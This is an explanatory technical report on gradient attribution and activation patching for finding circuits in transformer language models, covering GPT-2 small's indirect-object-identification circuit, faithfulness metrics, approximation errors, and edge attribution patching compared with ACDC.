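# Gradient attribution for tracing transformer circuits, and what its thresholds keep and discard

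## Components, circuits and activation patching

Gradient attribution estimates how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to a given output. Researchers use it mainly on transformers, the networks behind current language models, and mainly to find circuits. A circuit is a small set of parts, with the connections between them, that produces one behaviour, such as choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. The method scores each part or connection, and the researcher then drops those that score below a chosen threshold and studies the rest.

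The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as the study of a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms humans can understand. One motive is safety. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a faithful circuit may reveal reasoning steps that never appear in the model's written output. This only works if the parts in the circuit cause the output. A gradient score estimates that causal effect, while activation patching measures it directly by changing a part, running the model and observing how the output changes.

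### A transformer as a graph

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and circuit researchers have studied it more than any other model. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

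Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe these components as users of a shared channel, the residual stream. The stream is one running vector per token position. Each component reads from it, computes something and adds the result back:

stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the layer's heads + output of its MLP

At any depth, the stream is the token's initial vector plus everything the components have added so far. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes this sum as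 one term per head and one per MLP, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

Because component outputs are added together, each component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, not just those one layer down. A head in the last layer can therefore use the output of a head in the first layer directly. Researchers draw this as a graph whose nodes are the components and whose edges run from each earlier component to each later one. The model's code computes only the running total, not separate connections, but each edge is still well defined because one can subtract a single component's contribution from another component's input and leave the rest unchanged.

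Researchers can choose how finely to divide a model into components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists several options, from whole heads and MLPs down to individual neurons, with or without a separate node for each token position. The usual graph has three edges from every earlier node to each head, one for each of the head's inputs. The query and key together determine which positions the head draws on, and the value determines what it carries over from them.

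### Mary, John and the metric

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named this prediction task indirect object identification (IOI) and traced how GPT-2 small performs it. IOI has been a standard test case for circuit methods ever since.

Tracing a behaviour requires a metric, a single number that measures how strongly the model shows it. For IOI the metric is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, and the right name beat the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two tokens, so 3.56 means that the model rates the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's average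 probability was only 49%. Much of the model's computation concerns whether a name should come next at all, and the logit difference leaves most of that out because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels. This is usually what the researcher wants. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference over plain probability because probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

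The sentence above is the clean prompt. Patching also needs a corrupted prompt, a matched sentence in which the behaviour changes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaces the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally". Neither Mary nor John is then the obvious recipient, and the metric falls to around zero. Zhang and Nanda use "Mary" instead, which makes "John" the right answer and the metric negative.

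The two corruptions test slightly different things. The first removes the information that a name has occurred twice, while the second keeps a repeated name but changes which one it is. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the original and corrupted prompts. A component that registers that the text is an English sentence does the same thing in both, so patching will not find it, however much the model depends on it.

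Some earlier work corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors. Zhang and Nanda found that this can give misleading results. With noise, one head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names appeared to hurt performance, although other evidence indicates that it helps. The anomaly disappeared when they swapped names instead. They tentatively suggest that noise pushes the model into states that never occur on real text.

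### Patching in two directions

An activation is the value that a component outputs on a particular run. Patching one component goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the chosen component's activation with the stored one. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered value.
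4. Subtract the new metric from the old.

The result is the patching effect. With *m* for the metric and *a* for the activation,

patching effect = *m*(clean) − *m*(clean, with *a* set to its corrupted value)

If, for example, the metric is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 2.9 after the patch, the effect is 0.6 and the component supports the answer "Mary". If the metric rises instead, the effect is negative and the component was pushing towards "John". Wang and colleagues found two such heads in the last two layers, which consistently write against the correct name. Sign conventions vary between papers. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) subtracts in the opposite order but also reverses the metric's sign, so a supporting component still has a positive effect.

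One can also go the other way: start from the corrupted run and restore a single clean activation. Zhang and Nanda express the outcome as a share of the lost performance,

restored share = [*m*(patched) − *m*(corrupted)] / [*m*(clean) − *m*(corrupted)]

where 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 that it brought the behaviour back completely. Heimersheim and Nanda call corrupting a clean run "noising" and restoring a corrupted run "denoising". Noising tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, denoising whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

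Noising and denoising can give different results for the same components. Suppose components A and B both feed a third, C. If C needs both (an AND gate), noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. Denoising them one at a time would therefore miss both. If C needs only one of them (an OR gate), denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other is enough. In that case, noising them one at a time would miss both.

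OR gates occur in trained models. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output in the last step are called name movers. When Wang and colleagues disabled all of them at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, nearly inactive until then, took over the copying.

No single-component experiment, in either direction, fully captures what components do jointly. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this for an idealised case in which the patched sites feed the rest of the model through linear connections. Among interactions that a cubic polynomial can describe, patching one site at a time cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions with two sites, and 71.4% with five. The first figure follows because a cubic polynomial in *x* and *y* has ten coefficients, and three of them, those on *xy*, *x*²*y* and *xy*², belong to terms that vanish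 whenever either variable is at a baseline of zero. These percentages describe what the experiment can detect in principle, and do not show how much of a real model's behaviour depends on the undetected terms.

Patching works on edges as well as nodes. To patch an edge, the researcher replaces a component's output in the input to only one later component. That input is still the usual sum, but with one term swapped for its corrupted value. Unlike patching whole nodes, this can distinguish a component that acts directly on the output from one that acts through an intermediary.

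### Ablation

Ablation overwrites an activation with a fixed value, so it doesn't require a corrupted prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the activation's average level, which is far from zero. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of prompts, which removes information that varies across the set but keeps what is constant.

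The choice of set matters because every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the repetition that the model needs to detect. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names and no repeats.

### When is a subgraph a good circuit?

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for IOI has 26 heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. A second group passes this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the other name.

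A plausible story is not enough, however, and two scores test the circuit itself. Faithfulness asks how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is gone. Write *m*(M) for the average metric of the full model, *m*(C) for its value with every node outside circuit C ablated, and *m*(∅) for its value with all nodes ablated. Then

faithfulness = [*m*(C) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(M) − *m*(∅)]

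A score of 1 means the circuit alone matches the full model. The score can exceed 1, since a circuit that omits the heads that make "Mary" less likely may outperform the full model.

Completeness runs the test in reverse by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest, M∖C:

completeness = [*m*(M∖C) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(M) − *m*(∅)]

The ideal completeness score is 0, although the name suggests that higher is better. A high score means that the model can still do the task without the circuit, so the circuit is incomplete. Arora and colleagues and Marks and colleagues both use this pair of ratios with mean ablation. For circuits made of edges, Hanna and colleagues feed corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit and use a run on the corrupted prompt in place of *m*(∅).

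Wang and colleagues originally measured faithfulness differently, as the plain gap between the full model's logit difference and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46 and the model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. Their completeness criterion was much more demanding than the current one. It required the circuit and the full model to perform alike after any subset of the circuit's nodes was removed from both. The circuit appeared to pass when tested on random subsets, but a search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference.

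Testing every subset is impossible for a circuit of this size, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives the unreliability of small samples as a reason to remove the whole circuit instead. This is a sensible simplification, but it tests only one of the exponentially many subsets in the original criterion, and a circuit can pass that test while failing others.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), which includes the IOI circuit among its case studies, reports that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often shift faithfulness scores significantly. A score such as "87% faithful" therefore means little without the ablation method and prompts used to obtain it.

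### Features as nodes

Heads and neurons are awkward units for an explanation because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set, plus an error term for whatever the sum misses. These directions, called features, serve as nodes because each is more likely than a head or neuron to stand for one recognisable concept.

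Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 features accounted for most of a small model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The advantage of features over neurons now looks smaller. Arora and colleagues read the neurons at an earlier point inside the MLP, used a better attribution rule, and came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness on a similar task with about 200 neurons of an 8-billion-parameter model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) found features no better than neurons on a different test, locating the variables of a hypothesised algorithm inside a model.

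### What exhaustive patching costs

Each patch needs its own forward pass, a full run of the model. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, in a graph whose nodes are its 144 heads, its 12 MLPs, the token embedding and the output. Of these edges, 31,320 lead into the queries, keys and values of heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits. One sentence is weak evidence about a behaviour, so researchers average over many. With 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, patching every edge separately takes more than 32 million runs of GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards.

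Exact patching takes far more runs on finer graphs. If each token position has its own nodes, the IOI graph has about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 small and about 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B, according to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). Larger models therefore need more runs, and each run takes longer. Mueller and colleagues could apply exact edge patching only to the smallest models in their benchmark. Conmy and colleagues automated the search through the edges, which saves human labour but still tests them one forward pass at a time. A gradient can approximate all the patching effects together, using two forward passes and one backward pass.

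## How a gradient scores a component

If we change only one component's activation, *a*, in the clean run, the metric *m* depends on *a* alone. The patching effect is the difference between *m* at the clean activation and *m* at the corrupted one. Activation patching runs the model again to get the second value. The gradient method skips that run and estimates the difference by multiplying the slope of *m* at the clean activation by the distance between the two activations. This assumes that the slope is constant between them.

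Mathematically, this is a first-order Taylor expansion, the straight-line approximation to a function near a point:

*m*(*a* corrupted) ≈ *m*(*a* clean) + gradient · (*a* corrupted − *a* clean)

Rearranging the terms gives the attribution score:

patching effect ≈ attribution score = gradient · (*a* clean − *a* corrupted)

Suppose an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the slope of the logit difference is 0.4. The score is 0.4 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.6, which predicts that patching will lower the logit difference by 0.6. Real activations are usually vectors. A head in GPT-2 small adds 768 numbers to the residual stream at each token position, so the gradient also has 768 entries. The dot in the formula means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

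The estimate is reliable only where *m* is close to a straight line between the clean and corrupted values. If the metric were *a*², with a clean value of 1 and a corrupted value of 0, the slope at 1 would be 2, so the score would be 2, twice the true drop of 1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the error as ½δᵀ*H*δ plus a remainder that is usually smaller, where δ is the change in the activation and *H* is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives.

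### Signs, and which run supplies the gradient

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gave the method its current name. The formula is older, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traces it to papers from 2016 and 2017 on pruning, the removal of dispensable parts of a network.

Papers differ in the sign of the score. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) subtracts the clean value from the corrupted one, so a component that supports the right answer gets a negative score when the metric is a logit difference. It then takes absolute values, which hides the sign. Hanna and colleagues subtract in the same order but use the gradient of a loss, defined as minus the metric, so a supporting component gets a positive score. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) uses clean minus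 corrupted to score the features of GPT-2 small models on IOI. This report does the same, so a positive score means that the component supports the behaviour.

A bigger difference is which run the gradient comes from. Syed, Hanna, Kramár and their colleagues all take it from the clean run, so the score estimates the effect of corrupting one activation in that run (noising). Nanda takes it from the corrupted run, so the score estimates the effect of restoring one clean activation (denoising). The subtraction is the same, but the slopes can be very different. In the *a*² example, the slope at the corrupted value is 0, so using it changes the score from 2 to 0, while the true difference is still 1.

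Researchers also have to decide how to average scores over prompts. A component that scores 0.5 on one prompt pair and −0.5 on another averages zero. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, which gives 0.5. Elimadi averages the signed scores and then ranks the features by absolute size, which favours features whose scores have the same sign across prompts.

### Correct scores that add up to the wrong total

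Even when each component's score is exact, the scores can misstate the components' combined effect. Let the metric be 2*a* + *bc*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the activations of three components, all equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The slopes with respect to *a*, *b* and *c* are 2, *c* and *b*, which equal 2, 1 and 1 on the clean run. Each activation changes by 1, so these are also the scores. They sum to 4, but corrupting all three components lowers the metric by only 3, from 3 to 0.

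Patching confirms each score. Setting *a* to 0 lowers the metric from 3 to 1, and setting either *b* or *c* to 0 lowers it from 3 to 2. Yet the scores sum to 4, while patching all three components lowers the metric by only 3. The product *bc* contributes 1 to the metric, and setting either *b* or *c* to 0 removes that entire contribution, so both scores include it.

Taking the gradient from the corrupted run gives the opposite error. When *b* and *c* are both 0, the slope with respect to each is 0, and restoring only one of them doesn't change the output.

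| Starting run | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Score of *c* | Sum | True effect of patching all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, corrupting activations | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Corrupted, restoring activations | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Each of the six scores equals the exact effect of patching its component alone, so a better approximation to single patches would not fix the mismatch, which comes from the interaction between *b* and *c*. In Zhang and Wang's formula, patching several components together adds a cross term for each pair whose slopes depend on each other. Here the cross term for *b* and *c* is 1, and subtracting it from 4 gives the correct 3. Zhang and Wang point out that measuring these terms for every pair would take a number of calculations that grows with the square of the number of components. Someone who reads "this component scored 1" as "this component contributes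 1 of the total" is assuming that there are no interactions, and the score is not a test of that.

Nanda notes that the scores of all heads in one layer sum to the score of that layer's attention output, because the output is the sum of the heads' outputs and the gradient is the same for each. Likewise, a head's scores at each token position sum to its total score. Scores from different layers don't add up this way. A head in layer 8 may behave differently on the two prompts partly because a head in layer 7 does, so adding their scores counts the shared part twice.

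### Why three passes are enough

One forward pass on each prompt gives every component's clean and corrupted activations. The gradients come from backpropagation, the procedure developers use in training to find how each weight affects the loss. It works backwards from the output, using the gradients at each layer to calculate those at the layer before. Gradients with respect to activations are intermediate results of this calculation, so a single backward pass yields all of them. Scoring each component then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

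This works because there is one metric and many activations. A second metric requires another backward pass. If the gradient comes from the clean run, it can be reused for a second corrupted prompt, which then requires only another forward pass.

Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much compute as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 1,200 heads. Patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, or about 30,000 times as much compute as attribution. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together and then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter.

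Gradient scoring saves more compute the more finely one divides the model. Patching the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small without separating positions takes only about 40 times as much compute as scoring them, so many researchers could compute the exact answer instead. But Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes when Chinchilla 70B, DeepMind's 2022 language model, processes one prompt of 1,024 tokens, which is too many to patch one by one. Scoring connections takes the same three passes, even though there are more connections than components.

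### Sensitivity, gradient times activation and direct logit attribution

The raw gradient is one of three quantities that are easy to confuse with the attribution score. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a measure of sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if the activation moved slightly. It doesn't measure whether the activation differs between the two prompts. If *a* in the example were 1 on both prompts, its gradient would still be 2, but its attribution score would be 2 × (1 − 1) = 0, which is correct because patching it would change nothing.

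Another is gradient times activation, which is the attribution score with a corrupted value of zero. For the unchanged *a* it gives 2, which is also correct, because it estimates the effect of a different intervention, zero ablation. Hanna and colleagues observe that the attribution score is essentially an existing method for scoring input tokens against a baseline, applied inside the model.

Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the model's final matrix to measure how much that output adds to a token's logit without passing through any later component. It needs no backward pass, but it misses indirect effects. For example, a head at the second "John" in an IOI sentence has a direct contribution of zero, even if the whole circuit depends on it, because the model computes the next word from the residual stream at the final position. A gradient attribution score includes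 indirect effects because the gradient runs back through every later component.

Direct logit attribution is also approximate. Before the final matrix, the model applies layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size. Removing a component changes the scaling factor slightly, but the usual calculation holds it fixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared this calculation with exact removal for every head in GPT-2 small, over 1,000 text sequences. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect, and zero in a version of the model retrained to work without layer normalisation.

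### The baseline changes the answer

A component's score is always relative to a baseline, the value that replaces its clean activation. When the gradient comes from the clean run, changing the baseline changes only the distance in the formula. In the 2*a* + *bc* example, a baseline of 0.5 for each component, which an average over many prompts might give, halves the scores to 1, ½ and ½. A corrupted prompt that changes *b* and *c* but leaves *a* at 1 gives scores of 0, 1 and 1. The model and the clean prompt are the same in all these cases, so it makes little sense to describe a component's importance without naming the baseline.

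Nanda describes a variant for attention that uses a baseline of zero. It multiplies each attention weight, the share of attention that one position gives to another, by its gradient on a single prompt. The variant works on any text because it needs no corrupted prompt, but it controls for less. On an IOI sentence, it may also pick up heads that help the model predict that some name comes next, whereas a well-matched corrupted prompt cancels these out.

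The choice of baseline also affects the results of exact patching. When Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of corrupted values, all three search methods they compared generally found subgraphs with a lower loss. They suggest that zeros may be more disruptive to components that work against the task. So the lower loss is not clear evidence that patching with zeros finds the real circuit more accurately.

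The choice of corrupted prompt can also make a high score ambiguous. If the corrupted IOI sentence reverses the right answer, the logit difference runs from −*x* to *x*. Nanda points out that wiping out both logits then brings the metric to 0, which counts as recovering half of the behaviour even though nothing has identified the right name. Corrupting with a third name largely avoids this, because the metric starts near 0.

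A related problem arises with factual recall. When the clean prompt is about the city of the Eiffel Tower, the corrupted prompt is about the Colosseum, and the metric is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", Nanda reports that two token positions matter in the early and middle layers. One explanation is that patching at one position brings in information about the Eiffel Tower, while patching at the other only damages the information about the Colosseum. Either effect would raise the metric, but only the first would show where the model stores or retrieves the fact about Paris.

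### The metric changes it too

A score has the units of its metric. If the metric is a logit difference, a score of 0.6 predicts a change of 0.6 logits. If the metric is a probability, the same component may score far lower, because the slope of a token's probability *p* with respect to its own logit is *p*(1 − *p*). That slope is about 0.25 at a probability of 49% and 0.001 at 99.9%. A component that raises the logit by the same small amount in both cases would score about 250 times lower in the second, only because the token's probability is already close to 1.

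Low probabilities cause a similar problem for exact patching. Suppose the odds of the right answer are 1 to 1,000,000 on the corrupted prompt and 1 to 1 on the clean one. A patch that raises the odds to 1 to 1,000 covers half the distance in logits but raises the probability by only a tenth of a percentage point. Nanda therefore recommends the logit difference for choices between two answers, and otherwise the logit or log probability of the right one. Nanda also suggests using a single neuron's activation as the metric instead of an output, so that a researcher can trace only what drives that neuron.

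Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To use it, a researcher compares the model's next-token probabilities after a patch with those of the clean run:

KL = sum over all tokens of *p*(clean) × log[*p*(clean) / *p*(patched)]

KL divergence can be used for any task, because it doesn't require choosing a right and a wrong answer. Conmy and colleagues also prefer it because a search that maximises a task metric can find a circuit that performs the task better than the full model, and so doesn't represent the model accurately. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that researchers often judge finished circuits by KL divergence, so scoring components with it uses the same measure as the later test. However, KL divergence discards the sign of a component's effect. Any departure from the clean output increases the divergence,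 whether the patched component was supporting the right name or opposing it.

KL divergence fails as a metric when the gradient is taken on the clean run. Before any patch, the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is zero. As Syed and colleagues explain, KL divergence can never be negative, so the clean run is a minimum, where every slope of a smooth function is zero. The slope with respect to each token's logit is also zero by direct calculation, because it equals the token's current probability minus its clean probability, and these are the same on the clean run. The chain rule then gives every component a gradient of zero.

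Suppose the clean run gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and patching one head makes them equal. The divergence rises from 0 to about 0.37, a large effect, but the head's score is exactly 0. Every other component also scores 0, regardless of its effect. These zeros result from using this metric with this method, so they don't show whether a component matters.

The slopes are generally not zero away from the clean run, so Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, a method called integrated gradients. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) applies the same idea to an adapter, a small set of weights added to a trained model. It averages the gradient over seven strengths of the adapter and reverses the sign to get what it calls importance. The difference in the study's main comparison was between 0.26 and 0.31 with four to seven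 strengths, but only 0.06 with one, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small

Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic in February and March 2022 and compared it with activation patching on IOI in GPT-2 small. The tests covered only one small model and one task, but later work still starts from their main finding. The attribution scores closely matched activation patching for the outputs of heads, for their queries, keys and values, for their attention patterns, and for the outputs of whole layers other than the first MLP. They matched poorly for that MLP and for the residual stream. The scores still recovered the broad outline of the known IOI circuit.

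Nanda's explanation was that a linear approximation works well for small changes. A single head contributes a small part of the residual stream, so replacing its output barely changes the model's behavior, whereas replacing the whole stream at a position changes everything downstream. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP seems to act as an extension of the token embedding. Tokens are discrete, so there is no particular reason for the model to behave sensibly halfway between "Mary" and "John".

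Layer normalisation was another suspected source of error. It rescales the stream to a fixed size, so making the stream longer without changing its direction has no effect on the result, and the gradient in that direction is zero. One head's output usually points in a very different direction from the stream as a whole, so the error is small. The error can be larger for a patch to the entire stream, because the patch can lie largely along the direction in which the gradient is zero.

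Layer normalisation does not seem to be the main cause of the error. Baroni and colleagues repeated the residual-stream comparison on 480 IOI prompts, using their version of GPT-2 small without layer normalisation and a control model with equal extra training. If normalisation were the main cause, removing it should have made the scores more accurate, but they became very slightly less accurate, by an amount well within the variation between layers. Other parts of the network must cause most of the error, at least in this model.

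The original post showed the agreement mainly as scatter plots. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, with Nanda as a co-author, later measured it using 100 IOI prompt pairs. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between attribution scores and exact patching effects was 0.98 for attention outputs, 0.75 for the residual stream and 0.20 for MLP outputs. The low MLP figure is probably compatible with Nanda's verdict that most layer outputs were fine, because a single badly wrong layer can pull down a correlation across all of them, and the first MLP again stood out in the 2025 results.

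The good result for attention does not hold for every model. In GPT-2 large, the correlation was 0.46 for attention outputs and 0.006 for MLP outputs. In Qwen2-7B, a newer model with 7 billion parameters, none of the three correlations reached 0.5. Size alone does not explain the low correlations, because Gemma 2 2B is larger than GPT-2 large and had correlations above 0.9 for both attention and MLP outputs.

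Other studies show the same unevenness. Syed and colleagues scored the connections of a small model that completes Python documentation, and the scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods layer by layer in models that control robots. The correlation was 0.95 for one model, GR00T N1.7, and 0.10 for another, π0.5, even with a group of poorly fitting perturbations excluded. Trusting the scores on a new model without patching at least a sample of components would be unwise.

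Nanda called the method a "useful but flawed exploratory technique" for generating hypotheses, and never proposed the scores as a substitute for patching. Nanda suggested scoring every component, then patching the highest-ranked ones exactly. Kramár and colleagues work the same way, so they test whether the scores rank components correctly, not whether the sizes are accurate. Exact patching then removes components that scored too high. A component that scored near zero by mistake is never patched, so for this use a missed component is the more serious error.

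## From scores for components to scores for connections

A list of high-scoring components doesn't show how they work together. Suppose heads A and B, in different layers, each have an attribution score of 0.6. A may pass information to B, which writes the answer to the output, or both may write to the output independently. In both cases, corrupting either head alone lowers the logit difference by 0.6, so the scores are identical. Corrupting both heads lowers it by 1.2 if they work independently, but by only 0.6 if A acts only through B and B depends entirely on A.

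The explanation of IOI depends on knowing how the heads are connected. Someone who knew only which 26 heads mattered would have to guess that some detect the repeated name and others use the result. Conmy and colleagues compiled a reference version of the circuit from the manual work, with 1,041 edges that describe how its components work together.

### The score of an edge

Take an edge from an earlier component *u* to a later component *v*. Patching the edge swaps only *u*'s term in the sum that makes up *v*'s input, so the input changes by exactly as much as *u*'s output does. The linear approximation from the last section, applied at *v*'s input, then gives

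edge score = gradient of *m* at *v*'s input · (*u*'s clean output − *u*'s corrupted output)

Nanda pointed out that one could score every pair of components this way. Syed and colleagues turned the idea into edge attribution patching (EAP), a method for finding circuits. EAP scores all the edges and keeps those with the largest absolute scores.

Suppose the residual stream is only two numbers wide. If *u* outputs (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (2, 3) on the corrupted one, the clean output minus the corrupted output is (1, −2). If the gradient at *v*'s input is (0.5, 0.1), the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.3, so corrupting this edge should lower the logit difference by about 0.3. In a real model, the score sums these dot products over token positions.

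Working out how a change in one vector affects another normally requires a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of numbers. Because of the residual stream, raising the third number in *u*'s output by 1 raises the third number in *v*'s input by 1 and changes none of the others. The matrix is therefore the identity and doesn't need to be computed. This makes the gradient at *v*'s input the right gradient for every edge that enters *v*, and one backward pass computes it.

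In GPT-2 small, 157 nodes write to the stream and 445 inputs read from it. A single matrix multiplication combines the 157 changes with the 445 gradients to score all 32,491 edges, which saves a lot of computation.

The signed scores of the edges leaving *u* add up exactly to *u*'s own score because, by the chain rule, the gradient at *u*'s output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs that read it. For example, a head that scores 0.6 might have two outgoing edges to later heads, one scoring 0.9 and the other −0.3. Taking absolute values, as Syed and colleagues do, loses this property.

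### EAP against ACDC

Before EAP, the main automatic method was the one that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). It removes edges one at a time by actual patching:

1. Start with the full graph and visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, patch one incoming edge with its corrupted value, keeping all previously removed edges patched.
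3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence from the full model's predictions.
4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

ACDC tests each edge in a graph that it has already pruned, so it can handle some OR gates. It removes the first of two interchangeable edges, because the second compensates, and then keeps the second, because the first is no longer there to compensate. However, the result can depend on the order of the tests, as Conmy and colleagues observed in one of their experiments.

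In the Greater-Than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a plausible later year. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges on this task, and human researchers had already identified all 68.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on Greater-Than, IOI and Docstring, in which a small model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. They treated the manually found circuits as the right answers. For each cutoff, they calculated the share of the manual circuit's edges that a method kept and the share of all other edges that it kept. Plotting the first share against the second over all cutoffs gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the method's performance. An area of 1 means the method separates the two groups of edges perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than random guessing.

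Conmy and colleagues had already measured these areas for ACDC, and for a simpler method that scores nodes by gradient and keeps every edge between the top-scoring ones:

| Task | ACDC, KL divergence | ACDC, task metric | Node scores, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.821 |

Node scores alone predict edges fairly well, which makes sense because an edge can't matter much if the nodes at its ends don't. On IOI and Greater-Than, node scores beat ACDC when both methods used the task metric. But ACDC's results depend heavily on the metric, and on Greater-Than the task metric made it do worse than guessing.

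EAP had the largest area on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did on the third. EAP used task metrics throughout because KL divergence has a gradient of zero on the clean run. On IOI, only six edges outside the manual circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

EAP's advantage in compute was much clearer. Like node scoring, it takes about as much compute as four forward passes, while ACDC may need one forward pass for each of the 32,491 edges, roughly 8,000 times as much. In their preprint, Syed and colleagues overstate ACDC's compute as growing exponentially with the number of nodes. ACDC tests each edge at most once, so its compute grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, which still made it impractical for large models.

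EAP only approximates patching, so it is odd that it beats a method that really patches, and accuracy does not explain the result. On Docstring, the only task where Syed and colleagues found it feasible to patch every edge individually, EAP's scores correlated weakly with the true effects and were on average about twice as large. EAP apparently ranks edges well enough despite estimating their effects poorly. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the manual circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and omit important ones, so a high area under the curve shows agreement with earlier researchers, who could have been wrong.

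Syed and colleagues recommended using EAP first, then running ACDC on the smaller graph that EAP selected. On Docstring, this combination gave better results than EAP alone.

### Direct and total effects

The effect of one component on another can be direct, or it can pass through components in between. Suppose that *u* feeds an intermediate node *w*, and both feed *v*:

*w* = 2*u*

*v* = *u* + 3*w*

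Let *u* be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. On the clean prompt, *w* is 2 and *v* is 7. If we set *u* to 0 but hold *w* at 2, *v* falls to 6, so the direct effect of *u* on *v* is 1. If we also recompute *w*, *v* falls to 0, so the total effect is 7.

In EAP's usual graph of heads and MLPs, the step from *u* to *v* is direct because only *u*'s own term in *v*'s input changes. But the gradient at *v*'s input includes the effects of every path from *v* to the output, so an EAP score combines *u*'s direct effect on *v* with *v*'s total effect on the metric.

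In graphs of features or neurons, researchers often want the slope of one feature's activation with respect to another's, but ordinary backpropagation from *v* to *u* follows every route between them. In the example, it returns 7. A graph with edges of 2 from *u* to *w*, 3 from *w* to *v* and 7 from *u* to *v* would include the indirect route twice, once as two separate edges and again within the edge from *u* to *v*.

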